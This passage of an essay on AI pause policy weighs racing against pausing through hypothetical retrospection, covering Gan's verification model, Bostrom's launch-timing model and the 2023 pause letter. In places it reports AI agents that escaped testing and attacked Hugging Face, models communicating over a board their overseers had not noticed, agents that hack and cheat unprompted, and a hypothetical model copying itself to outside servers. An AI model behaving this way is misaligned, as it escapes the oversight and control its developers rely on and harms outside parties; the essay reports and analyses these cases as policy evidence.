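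The two governments have still held talks. Eight days after Bessent's remark about the day after tomorrow, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the hotline for AI incidents later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

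After meeting Xi in Shenzhen later in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

These talks make it harder for either government to say that the other would never have discussed the danger, but they don't show that a pause was available. To use this defence, a government would have to point to a specific proposal, with inspections both sides could accept, and to the reply it received. So far, the public record contains hotlines and testing methods, which are useful but don't change the race.

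### What inspectors would have to catch

An agreement to pause needs a way to detect cheating. Gan uses the example of Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited facilities, and research becomes transparent.

Each part has its own weaknesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations come to need fewer chips, the first check to fail is the search for hidden computing capacity. Inspectors can find a large data centre but might miss a single rack of machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce limits on research as well as chips, since better methods can make up for less hardware. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work, such as running existing models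 for customers.

In Gan's model, inspectors must find a secret project, and the other country must restart development, before the cheater catches up. The time a cheater needs to catch up shrinks during a pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. If computing power doubles every six months, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. If the follower starts after a year and inspectors take ten months to notice, it will already have overtaken the leader.

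Inspectors don't have to catch every cheater to deter cheating. Gan gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for a race, which is what follows if inspectors catch the cheat in time. If they do so with probability *p*, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. This is surprisingly low, but a country that miscalculated and cheated anyway would then succeed 68% of the time. A government worried about permanent defeat would want much better odds.

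As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. Eventually, inspections cost more than a country gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never sign. If restarting takes two months, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

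Gan stresses that these dates come from illustrative inputs. The costs of inspection and the value each country places on winning are assumptions, and the model leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which may be a large part of why arms control is rare. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the dates. A five-year pause, as in Plan A, would need stricter inspections in its later years than in its first.

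Rivals have less time to react when the gap between them is smaller. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A government that believes the gap has almost closed therefore has a weaker case for pausing alone and would find an agreement harder to negotiate.

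China would need protection as well, since an American laboratory could use a pause to build an unbeatable lead in secret. Gan's main example assumes that China always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as the Americans acquire chips, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months. An agreement that inspected Chinese data centres more thoroughly than American ones would give China little reason to sign.

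A high risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to enforce. The threat to restart the race deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out. If a race carries an 80% risk of disaster, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. In the version of Gan's model with that risk, inspections can't deter cheating until safety research has made a race less deadly, which takes six months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

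Baker (2023) is more hopeful, concluding in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would be about as hard as the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could quickly complete once they had the political will. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that government and industry form a consortium to build this technology.

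Preparation therefore affects how well either choice can be defended after a rival wins. A government that raced because nobody could verify a pause would have to say what it had done to make verification possible. A government that signed an agreement and lost to a cheat would have to show that its inspectors could have caught the cheat in time. It should also have planned for leaving the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and a fixed term, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. Discovering a secret project would be an obvious reason to withdraw, but that would help only if the country could still restart development before its rival caught up.

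## Futures in which benefits come late or never

Even a pause that keeps AI under control and gives no rival the lead harms people who needed AI's benefits sooner. Suppose the leading countries stop frontier development in 2027 and resume two years later. The transition goes well, and in the 2030s AI systems help researchers cure most cancers. A woman who died a year before the cure would have lived if development had continued, and her family wants to know why it stopped. A man in another country spent his whole working life in poverty that faster growth might have ended sooner.

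### A delay or a permanent loss

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is roughly 62 million a year. A one-year pause would cause fewer deaths than this, because even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could not prevent every death from the day of its launch. Doctors would still have to test new treatments, and companies would have to manufacture them. A pause would also cause smaller losses, such as the extra year that customers in Gan's model wait for each improvement in AI services.

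The people who chose a short pause can tell the woman's family that it lowered a danger to everyone alive, including her. They would need to show that they had good reason to expect this and that researchers used the time.

This defence doesn't work for a permanent pause. Safety research during a pause is useful mainly because it makes a later launch safer, and here nobody ever launches. Every later generation also goes without the cures. Someone who chose a permanent ban would have to argue that superintelligence could never become safe enough, or that people could get most of its benefits in other ways. The evidence available in 2026 doesn't justify much confidence in the first claim.

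Governments could drift into a permanent ban, though few would choose one outright. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who decides to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. If a leading company pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A well-enforced global pause is therefore the most likely to lose the benefits permanently, though it also protects best against a secret race.

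This drift is foreseeable, so a coalition that signed a temporary pause could not excuse a permanent one as bad luck. It should have agreed in advance on what would end the pause. Setting a date for the pause to expire unless governments renew it would help, although development might then resume while the danger was still high.

### A risky operation

Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use. Without surgery, the patient's daily risk of dying is small, but it adds up, and they will probably die within months. Surgery might kill them immediately, but if it succeeds they gain many years of better health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say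 everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. It also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. Excluding future generations is a large restriction, because his own earlier work argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made human extinction less likely.

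The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let L0 be people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and L1 their life expectancy if a launch succeeds. A launch kills everyone at once with probability p. People can then expect to live

(1 − p) × L1 + p × 0 years

after a launch, and L0 years without one. The launch raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × L1 > L0. Dividing by L1 and rearranging gives

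p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

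The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and if it added five, 11%.

Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to say he calls a 97% risk acceptable, because his model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. The model leaves out how the risks and benefits are distributed, and it values the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But its wording makes the misreading easy, since the table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk" and the abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting".

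### When waiting is worth it

A patient might postpone surgery if a safer method is on its way. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe every year, while people keep dying of other causes. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety research reduces p. If p falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until

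p ≤ (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Waiting another year gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that might have saved them. The wait is worthwhile as long as that year's safety research reduces the risk enough to offset that chance of dying. The table combines this rule with some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
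|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress shortens the wait in the model, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, launch would come with a 69% chance of killing everyone. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done. Nobody has measured safety productivity, so nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world.

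The model seems to overstate the harm of a short pause because it uses an annual death rate of 2.5%. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year. At the model's rate, a one-year pause raises life expectancy if it cuts a 10% risk of catastrophe to below 7.8%. At the actual rate, cutting it to 9.4% is enough. The difference shrinks over longer waits, because the people now alive grow older and die at a higher rate. So even someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive could defend a one-year pause that improved safety fairly modestly.

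### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the original model is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the distant centuries count for less and the wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which suggests that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Allowing for this raises the wait to 8.4 years.

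The timing of safety progress makes a bigger difference to Bostrom's advice. Before anyone can build AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months after that, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. A pause is therefore most useful just after a developer reaches AGI and before it deploys the system widely. In many of his scenarios, this pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up development beforehand to reach this period sooner.

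He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also prefers a policy that responds to evidence over a fixed launch date. In one version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly as it becomes safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. Researchers can use the tests to identify a terrible system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests are also useless if the people in charge won't act on the results.

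One weakness of this advice is that, in the model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. If a much more capable system could also escape during testing, that stage would be dangerous too, and reaching it quickly would leave less time to secure it. The advice also requires the leading developer to be far enough ahead to pause before launch, and Bostrom himself estimates its lead at a few months.

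### What life expectancy leaves out

Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on extinction risk, was shocked by this paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one perspective implies, while politicians and AI executives may take the result as advice. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations to a later paper that may come too late.

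In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth. He thought it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can study such parts one at a time. One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another participant defended the perspective, arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

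Even a limited concern for future people can justify a longer wait before launch. One participant suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Under hypothetical retrospection, choosers apply their own values, so a chooser who cares at all about future generations cannot defend an early launch with Bostrom's figures alone.

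Living people also want things that a count of life-years does not include. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the discussion, mentioned that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis, which is significant because that wish may be many people's main reason to oppose a gamble.

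Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and a dying patient might answer differently from a healthy person. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) reports that one enthusiast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction, still far below 97%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers.

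The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom replied in the forum that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as it can inform a patient. This is fair, but a launch can't be limited to the people who would benefit from it. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to every life. It would raise the life expectancy of someone with 5 years left if the risk of death were below 80%, but for a child with 75 years left the risk would have to be below 21%. At a 50% risk, a launch would raise the older person's life expectancy and lower the child's.

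Bostrom notices this conflict and argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. But that doesn't entitle the old to decide for the young. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a personal veto would amount to banning any large project, so he asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A government that won such an election before pausing would have a better answer for the woman's family, though she might have voted against it.

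### Are deaths from delay like road deaths?

Hansson accepts expected values as a guide when chance averages out over many similar events, as with road accidents. Deaths from disease seem to meet this condition. If doctors had a finished cure that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, a government that withheld it for a year could expect to look back on about 100,000 deaths. An AI takeover would be a unique event, so the case against pausing may seem to rest on solid statistics and the case for pausing on guesswork.

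But the cure does not exist yet. Whether a pause would lose those lives depends on whether AI would have produced a cure, how soon, and whether people would have kept control of the AI. These are one-off uncertainties that affect all the patients together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year. The expected loss from a year's delay is 15 million lives, but the actual loss is either 30 million or none. Adding more patients does not average this out, so the large-numbers argument supports the count of deaths only once a cure exists. Until then, the charge against pausing is easier to quantify than the charge against racing, but that does not make it stronger. The charge against pausing would become stronger if AI systems were already producing working treatments and a pause stopped them.

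Even on expected values alone, the case against pausing is not clearly stronger. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die in a year. A critic of pausing who dismisses this figure as speculative should be equally suspicious of estimates of the lives that undiscovered cures would save.

Expected values also leave out some reasonable concerns, which conflict here. Hansson's concern to avoid unlikely catastrophes would favour a pause. Another concern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to spare particular individuals a very high risk. Given a choice between a 90% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing each of a hundred people, someone who maximises expected utility exposes the one person, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1. Many people would find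 that unfair. A dying patient could make a similar complaint about a pause, since they face almost certain death while everyone else avoids a much smaller risk.

### Withholding a cure and imposing a risk

The patient's complaint differs from that of someone killed in a takeover, because the disease was already going to kill the patient. Hansson's right against risk protects people from dangers that others' actions create. If a company slows its research, the patient is no worse off than if the company had never existed, but a takeover kills people who would otherwise have lived. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so imposing a deadly risk needs more justification than delaying a benefit.

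This defence works better for a company than for a government. A company that pauses only stops its own work, and competitors may still find the cure. A government that bans frontier development stops other people from helping. It is like a bystander who holds back somebody about to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer. The bystander would need a very good reason, such as that the rescue could sink a boat full of passengers.

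Some patients die while regulators wait for trial results on a drug that would have saved them. Most people accept this delay because an unsafe drug could kill many others. A dying patient can at least volunteer for a trial and take on the risk themselves. But pursuing a cure through frontier AI also puts everyone else at risk, so the patient's consent isn't enough.

Bostrom relies on a similar distinction. A critic pointed out that his simplest model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to regard killing people by lottery differently from allowing technological progress to continue. If that distinction matters, it also helps to defend those who pause, because they let people die of diseases they did not cause. It does less to defend the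 companies that race, because they build the dangerous systems themselves.

People still have some duty to help others when they can, and governments have a stronger duty towards their own citizens. A pause would be very hard to defend to the woman's family if it had stopped medical research that posed no danger of a takeover. Specialised AI systems might find treatments without anyone building more capable general models. Bostrom accepts that such systems could bring a breakthrough against ageing, which would make a much longer wait for superintelligence reasonable. A government that paused frontier development should therefore have kept funding medical research with specialised AI.

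The man who stayed poor has a weaker complaint about the delay itself, because earlier growth might not have reached him. Many poor people already die of diseases that doctors know how to treat. Anyone who argues for racing on his behalf would need a plan for getting the benefits to him, and a government that paused could have helped him a good deal with existing medicines.

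## Futures in which the transition goes well

Suppose it is 2040, people control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and doctors can cure most cancers. Hardly anyone is angry about how fast developers moved in the 2020s, and the executives who set the pace publicly credit their own foresight for the outcome. Under Hansson's method, those executives still have to show that they had good reason for their choice when they made it.

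The good outcome can't be that reason, because nobody knew about it in advance. A company that raced without strong grounds for thinking a takeover was very unlikely chose wrongly and was lucky. The people it endangered can also complain, though unharmed, because Hansson's right against risk covers exposure to risk as well as injury. Similarly, a patient who recovers fully has good reason to be angry on learning that the surgeon was drunk.

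Many people think that outcomes do affect blame, which philosophers discuss as moral luck. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a truck driver neglects to check his brakes. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself far more than if no child had appeared, although he was equally careless either way. Someone who shares this view could blame a racing company less if its gamble succeeded. But this concerns how harshly to judge people afterwards, and a company deciding in 2026 can't choose to be lucky. The driver couldn't choose an empty road either, and he should have checked his brakes whether or not a child appeared.

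### Why survival is weak evidence

A defender of racing might instead treat the good outcome as evidence that the danger had always been small. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) comes close to this argument when it observes that, three years after the 2023 letter, "humans are still around".

Survival is only weak evidence that the race was low-risk. Suppose a historian in 2040 initially thinks the race was equally likely to have carried a 1% or a 10% risk of takeover. The chance of avoiding takeover was 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the historian's probability for the higher risk should fall from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

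A further problem, sometimes called the anthropic shadow, arises if a takeover would have killed everyone. Historians exist only in futures where humanity survived, so they will always find that it survived, however large the risk was. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* doubts that this effect is real. The historian's calculation doesn't depend on whether it is, because it counts survival as full evidence about the risk and the estimate still hardly changes.

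The observation about 2023 is weaker still, because the letter expressed concern about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and did not predict a catastrophe by 2026. Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates its strategy has a similar weakness. The absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of how well Anthropic would manage dangerous models, since METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause one.

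### A pause that proved unnecessary

If the leading countries paused for two years and researchers then discovered that alignment was much easier than they had feared, the people who chose the pause could still defend their decision. They could argue that, when they decided, alignment might still have turned out to be hard, just as a factory owner whose fire alarm never went off can argue that there might have been a fire.

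This defence works well for precautions that do little harm. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) cites that worry as a reason to doubt Anthropic's present warnings, since GPT-2 "in hindsight seems quaint, not dangerous". But the decision should be judged by what was known in 2019, when nobody had experience with such a model, and a delay of a few months did little harm.

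Some of the measures that developers are trying in 2026 would also cause only short delays. Lifland (2026) estimates their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians with a lot of uncertainty, but if such delays proved unnecessary, few people would have much to complain about.

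Lifland thinks, however, that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". A pause that long is more like the expensive sprinklers, which the owner could reasonably refuse, than the alarm. It also differs from both because it burdens people who did not choose it, such as patients who wait longer for a cure, whereas the owner would buy the alarm or sprinklers with their own money.

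A long pause might also be hard to end, whereas installing an alarm doesn't risk making the building unusable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, that markets are easily frightened, and that a pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress in which only chips would keep gradually improving. This is a guess about investors, and companies would still earn billions from their existing models during a pause. But it is plausible enough that a coalition planning a five-year pause should prepare for an AI winter.

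The owner also knows for certain that there was no fire. If models are safe after a pause, it may be impossible to tell whether the pause was necessary, because research done during it could have made them safe. Researchers could try to find out by training a new model with the old safety methods, in a secure setting, and checking whether it misbehaved. If it did, the research had probably helped, and if not, the pause was probably unnecessary.

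Such results can arrive during the pause and change what its supporters are justified in believing. A decision in 2027 to pause for two years may be defensible, but if strong evidence of safety appears in the first six months, continuing the pause is a new decision that needs its own defence. People who ignored that evidence couldn't use the fire alarm comparison to excuse themselves.

### The refusal to pause in 2023

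The leading laboratories refused to pause in 2023, and no catastrophe has followed. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause at that time "made little sense", because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He wrote this knowing how much more researchers have learned from later models, so his argument needs to be checked against the evidence available in 2023.

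People made this argument at the time. Two weeks before the letter, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that many of the company's most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In July, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that most AI systems were still passive and merely conversed with users. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that their theoretical work in that period achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas.

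Put together, the 2023 argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment researchers learn mainly by experimenting on models that show the problems they want to solve.
2. The models of 2023 hardly showed the most serious problems.
3. A pause would therefore have produced little useful research.
4. It would also have carried risks, such as a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

The second step was doubtful even then. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could, when prompted, trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test designed to keep bots out. Anthropic's own March post listed dishonesty and "a stated desire for power" among the behaviours that developers had already seen. Astral Codex Ten reported that the few alignment researchers its author had asked "still have their hands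 full with GPT-4". The sample is small, but it suggests that at least some researchers could have used the time. Belrose's historical comparison doesn't quite fit either, because researchers before 2020 had no such models, whereas during a pause they would have had GPT-4.

Six months would still have been a very short pause. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that the companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model anyway. If they were right, the pause would have had little effect, good or bad.

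The time would have been better spent on setting up regulation than on alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published three weeks after the letter, listed seven tasks for governments, including requiring outside audits, controlling access to large amounts of computing power, setting up national AI agencies and making developers liable for harm. Only one was to fund technical safety research, and a government doesn't need a more capable model to set up an agency. The institute admitted that this would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would focus political will. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had already halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the conference they prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for doing the research safely.

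Companies could have started on an agreement too. By the end of September 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* had set out a scheme for joint pauses, including the safety thresholds that companies would have to reach before resuming. If they had practised the scheme on weak models, they would have had a procedure ready for the summer of 2026.

Limits are also easier to accept before much money depends on breaking them. The letter affected very few companies. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had made a profit for two quarters in a row, as Karpf notes, so a pause would have threatened far more. People could have foreseen this. Anthropic warned in March 2023 that rapid progress might set off competitive races, and Amodei urged senators that July to set policy for where the technology would be in two or three years. He also told them that rigorous safety standards might slow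 development substantially, and that "this may be a necessary outcome". So in 2023 he thought a slowdown could make sense if it followed from safety tests.

Amodei could reply that governments were free to do all this while training continued, and in 2023 he recommended mandatory testing without asking for a pause. This seems a good answer to the letter, but it doesn't excuse anyone who also neglected the institutions.

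| Disputed point | What people could know in 2023 | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Could researchers learn from the models? | Most models only conversed, but GPT-4 could deceive a person when prompted | The agents of 2026 hack and cheat unprompted, and are far more useful to study |
| How near was the danger? | Amodei expected grave threats to national security within two to three years | No catastrophe had happened by December 2026, but agents had attacked outside companies |
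| Would limits become harder to agree on? | Anthropic had warned of competitive races | Leading developers were preparing to sell shares to the public |

Only the middle column counts towards the verdict. On that evidence, refusing a six-month pause was defensible, though not as obviously right as Amodei suggests. Failing to use the next three years to set up audits, agencies and a procedure for pausing together is much harder to defend, especially for governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Whether or not this complaint is fair, it is the right kind because it concerns the evidence people had at the time.

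### What a near miss would change

A near miss is much better evidence about the size of a risk than survival is. Suppose the historian of 2040 assumes four near misses for every takeover. The chance of a near miss was then 4% if the risk of takeover was 1%, and 40% if it was 10%. If the historian finds a near miss in the records, the probability of the higher risk rises from 50% to 91%. If a thorough search finds none, that probability falls to about 34%. The four-to-one ratio is invented, but the example shows why a race with no near misses would be more reassuring than one known only to have ended well.

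A near miss that comes to light in 2040 changes the verdict on an earlier decision only if the developer knew about it at the time, or would have known after looking as hard as it should have. Suppose that in 2028 a model tried to copy itself to outside servers and failed only because of a network fault. If the developer saw the logs and went on to train a larger model anyway, the safe outcome wouldn't excuse that decision. If a safeguard designed to prevent such copying had stopped the model instead, the event would help the developer's defence.

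The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real case. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. He thinks that how much more alarmed people should be depends on what they already believed about the difficulty of alignment, the models' abilities and the quality of supervision. Someone who had trusted the supervision should change their mind a good deal, though the incident would add little for anyone who already thought it was poor.

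A sceptic can object that this was an ordinary accident, because agents that did so little damage were nowhere near a takeover. That is a fair point about the agents' abilities, but supervision may be no better when agents are more capable. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. If a developer keeps racing without checking its own training systems, it could not tell the historian of 2040 that it had no reason to check.

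## Comparing the options across all four futures

A developer or government must choose a pace before it knows which future will follow. Racing is easiest to defend if a rival wins, and stopping together is easiest to defend after a takeover. Under Hansson's method, much therefore depends on how defensible each option is in the future where it is hardest to defend. The numerical grades below compare the options on this basis, but they are invented, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

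A grade of 0 means the choice was defensible. A 1 means people have a fair complaint, but the chooser can answer most of it. A 2 means the choice was seriously wrong, and a 3 means it was gravely wrong. For now, the comparison assumes that the chooser can take any of the five options and will carry it out competently. Under these assumptions, racers protect their models from theft, a country that pauses keeps studying the models it has, and a coordinated pause comes with inspectors and a plan for ending it.

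### Grades from someone who fears a takeover

Grader A thinks that a takeover is a serious danger if developers race, and that a country beaten by a rival could probably recover in time.

| Option | Takeover | Rival dominates | Benefits lost | Safe transition | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Continue | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
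| Unilateral pause | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Coordinated pause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After a takeover, A gives both accelerating and continuing a 3, because the warnings were public and neither option left enough time for safety research. Continuing is a little easier to defend, since the chooser only kept up with competitors, but A considers both gravely wrong. Pacing gets a 1 because the chooser gave researchers more time but kept building more capable systems. A unilateral pause also gets a 1, because the chooser could foresee that a less careful competitor might carry on. A coordinated pause gets a 0 because its members stopped every project they could find.

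If a rival dominates, A has no complaint against accelerating or continuing, because the chooser didn't give away any of the lead. Pacing gets a 1 because the chooser knowingly gave up part of the lead. A coordinated pause gets a 1 because its members relied on inspectors who missed a secret project. A unilateral pause gets a 2 because the chooser gave up more of the lead and received no promise in return.

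If cures come late or never, accelerating and continuing get a 0 because the chooser did nothing to delay them. (A would grade them more harshly if racing had caused a disaster that led legislators to ban AI, but their highest grade is already 3.) Pacing and both kinds of pause get a 1 because they delayed treatment for sick people who had no say, though A thinks there was a good reason.

After a safe transition, accelerating gets a 2 because the chooser risked everyone's lives to get ahead and was lucky. Continuing gets a 1, since the chooser took a similar gamble under pressure from competitors. The three slower options get a 0 even if the caution proved unnecessary, like the fire alarm that never went off. (Whether one gamble can deserve different grades in different futures is open to dispute.)

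No option gets a 0 in every future, so A has to use Hansson's fallback and choose the option whose highest grade is lowest. Pacing and a coordinated pause tie, each with a highest grade of 1.

### Breaking the tie

A could break the tie with Kolker and colleagues' fallback of choosing the action least likely to end in a justified complaint. This requires probabilities, which are also invented here.

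| Option | Takeover | Rival dominates | Benefits lost | Safe transition | Chance of a grade above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Coordinated pause | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 55% |

If every grade above 0 counts as a justified complaint, pacing leads to a justified complaint in 50% of cases (10 + 15 + 25). A coordinated pause leads to one in 55% (15 + 40), since A has no complaint against it after a takeover. Pacing therefore wins narrowly, but the pause would win with 49% if A thought it would lose the benefits in 34% of cases instead of 40% and end safely in the other 6%.

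Kolker and colleagues apply a stricter test than counting grades, because a complaint also requires an alternative that was less likely to lead to the same kind of wrong.

This comparison covers only pacing and a coordinated pause, and assumes that a takeover, a rival's victory and the loss of benefits each violate a separate principle. Someone harmed by a takeover can complain about pacing, because the pause would have halved the danger. Someone who missed a cure can complain only about the pause, because it was more likely to delay the cure. A rival's victory gives no grounds for complaint against either option, since both carry a 15% chance of one. The chance of a justified complaint is 10% for pacing and 40% for the pause, so on these assumptions pacing is clearly better.

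But this method gives a complaint about a takeover the same weight as one about a late cure. A, who fears a takeover most, has good reason to reject this equal weighting and choose the coordinated pause, because the pause carries half the danger.

### Grades from someone who fears a rival

Grader B thinks that a takeover is unlikely and that a rival's victory would be permanent.

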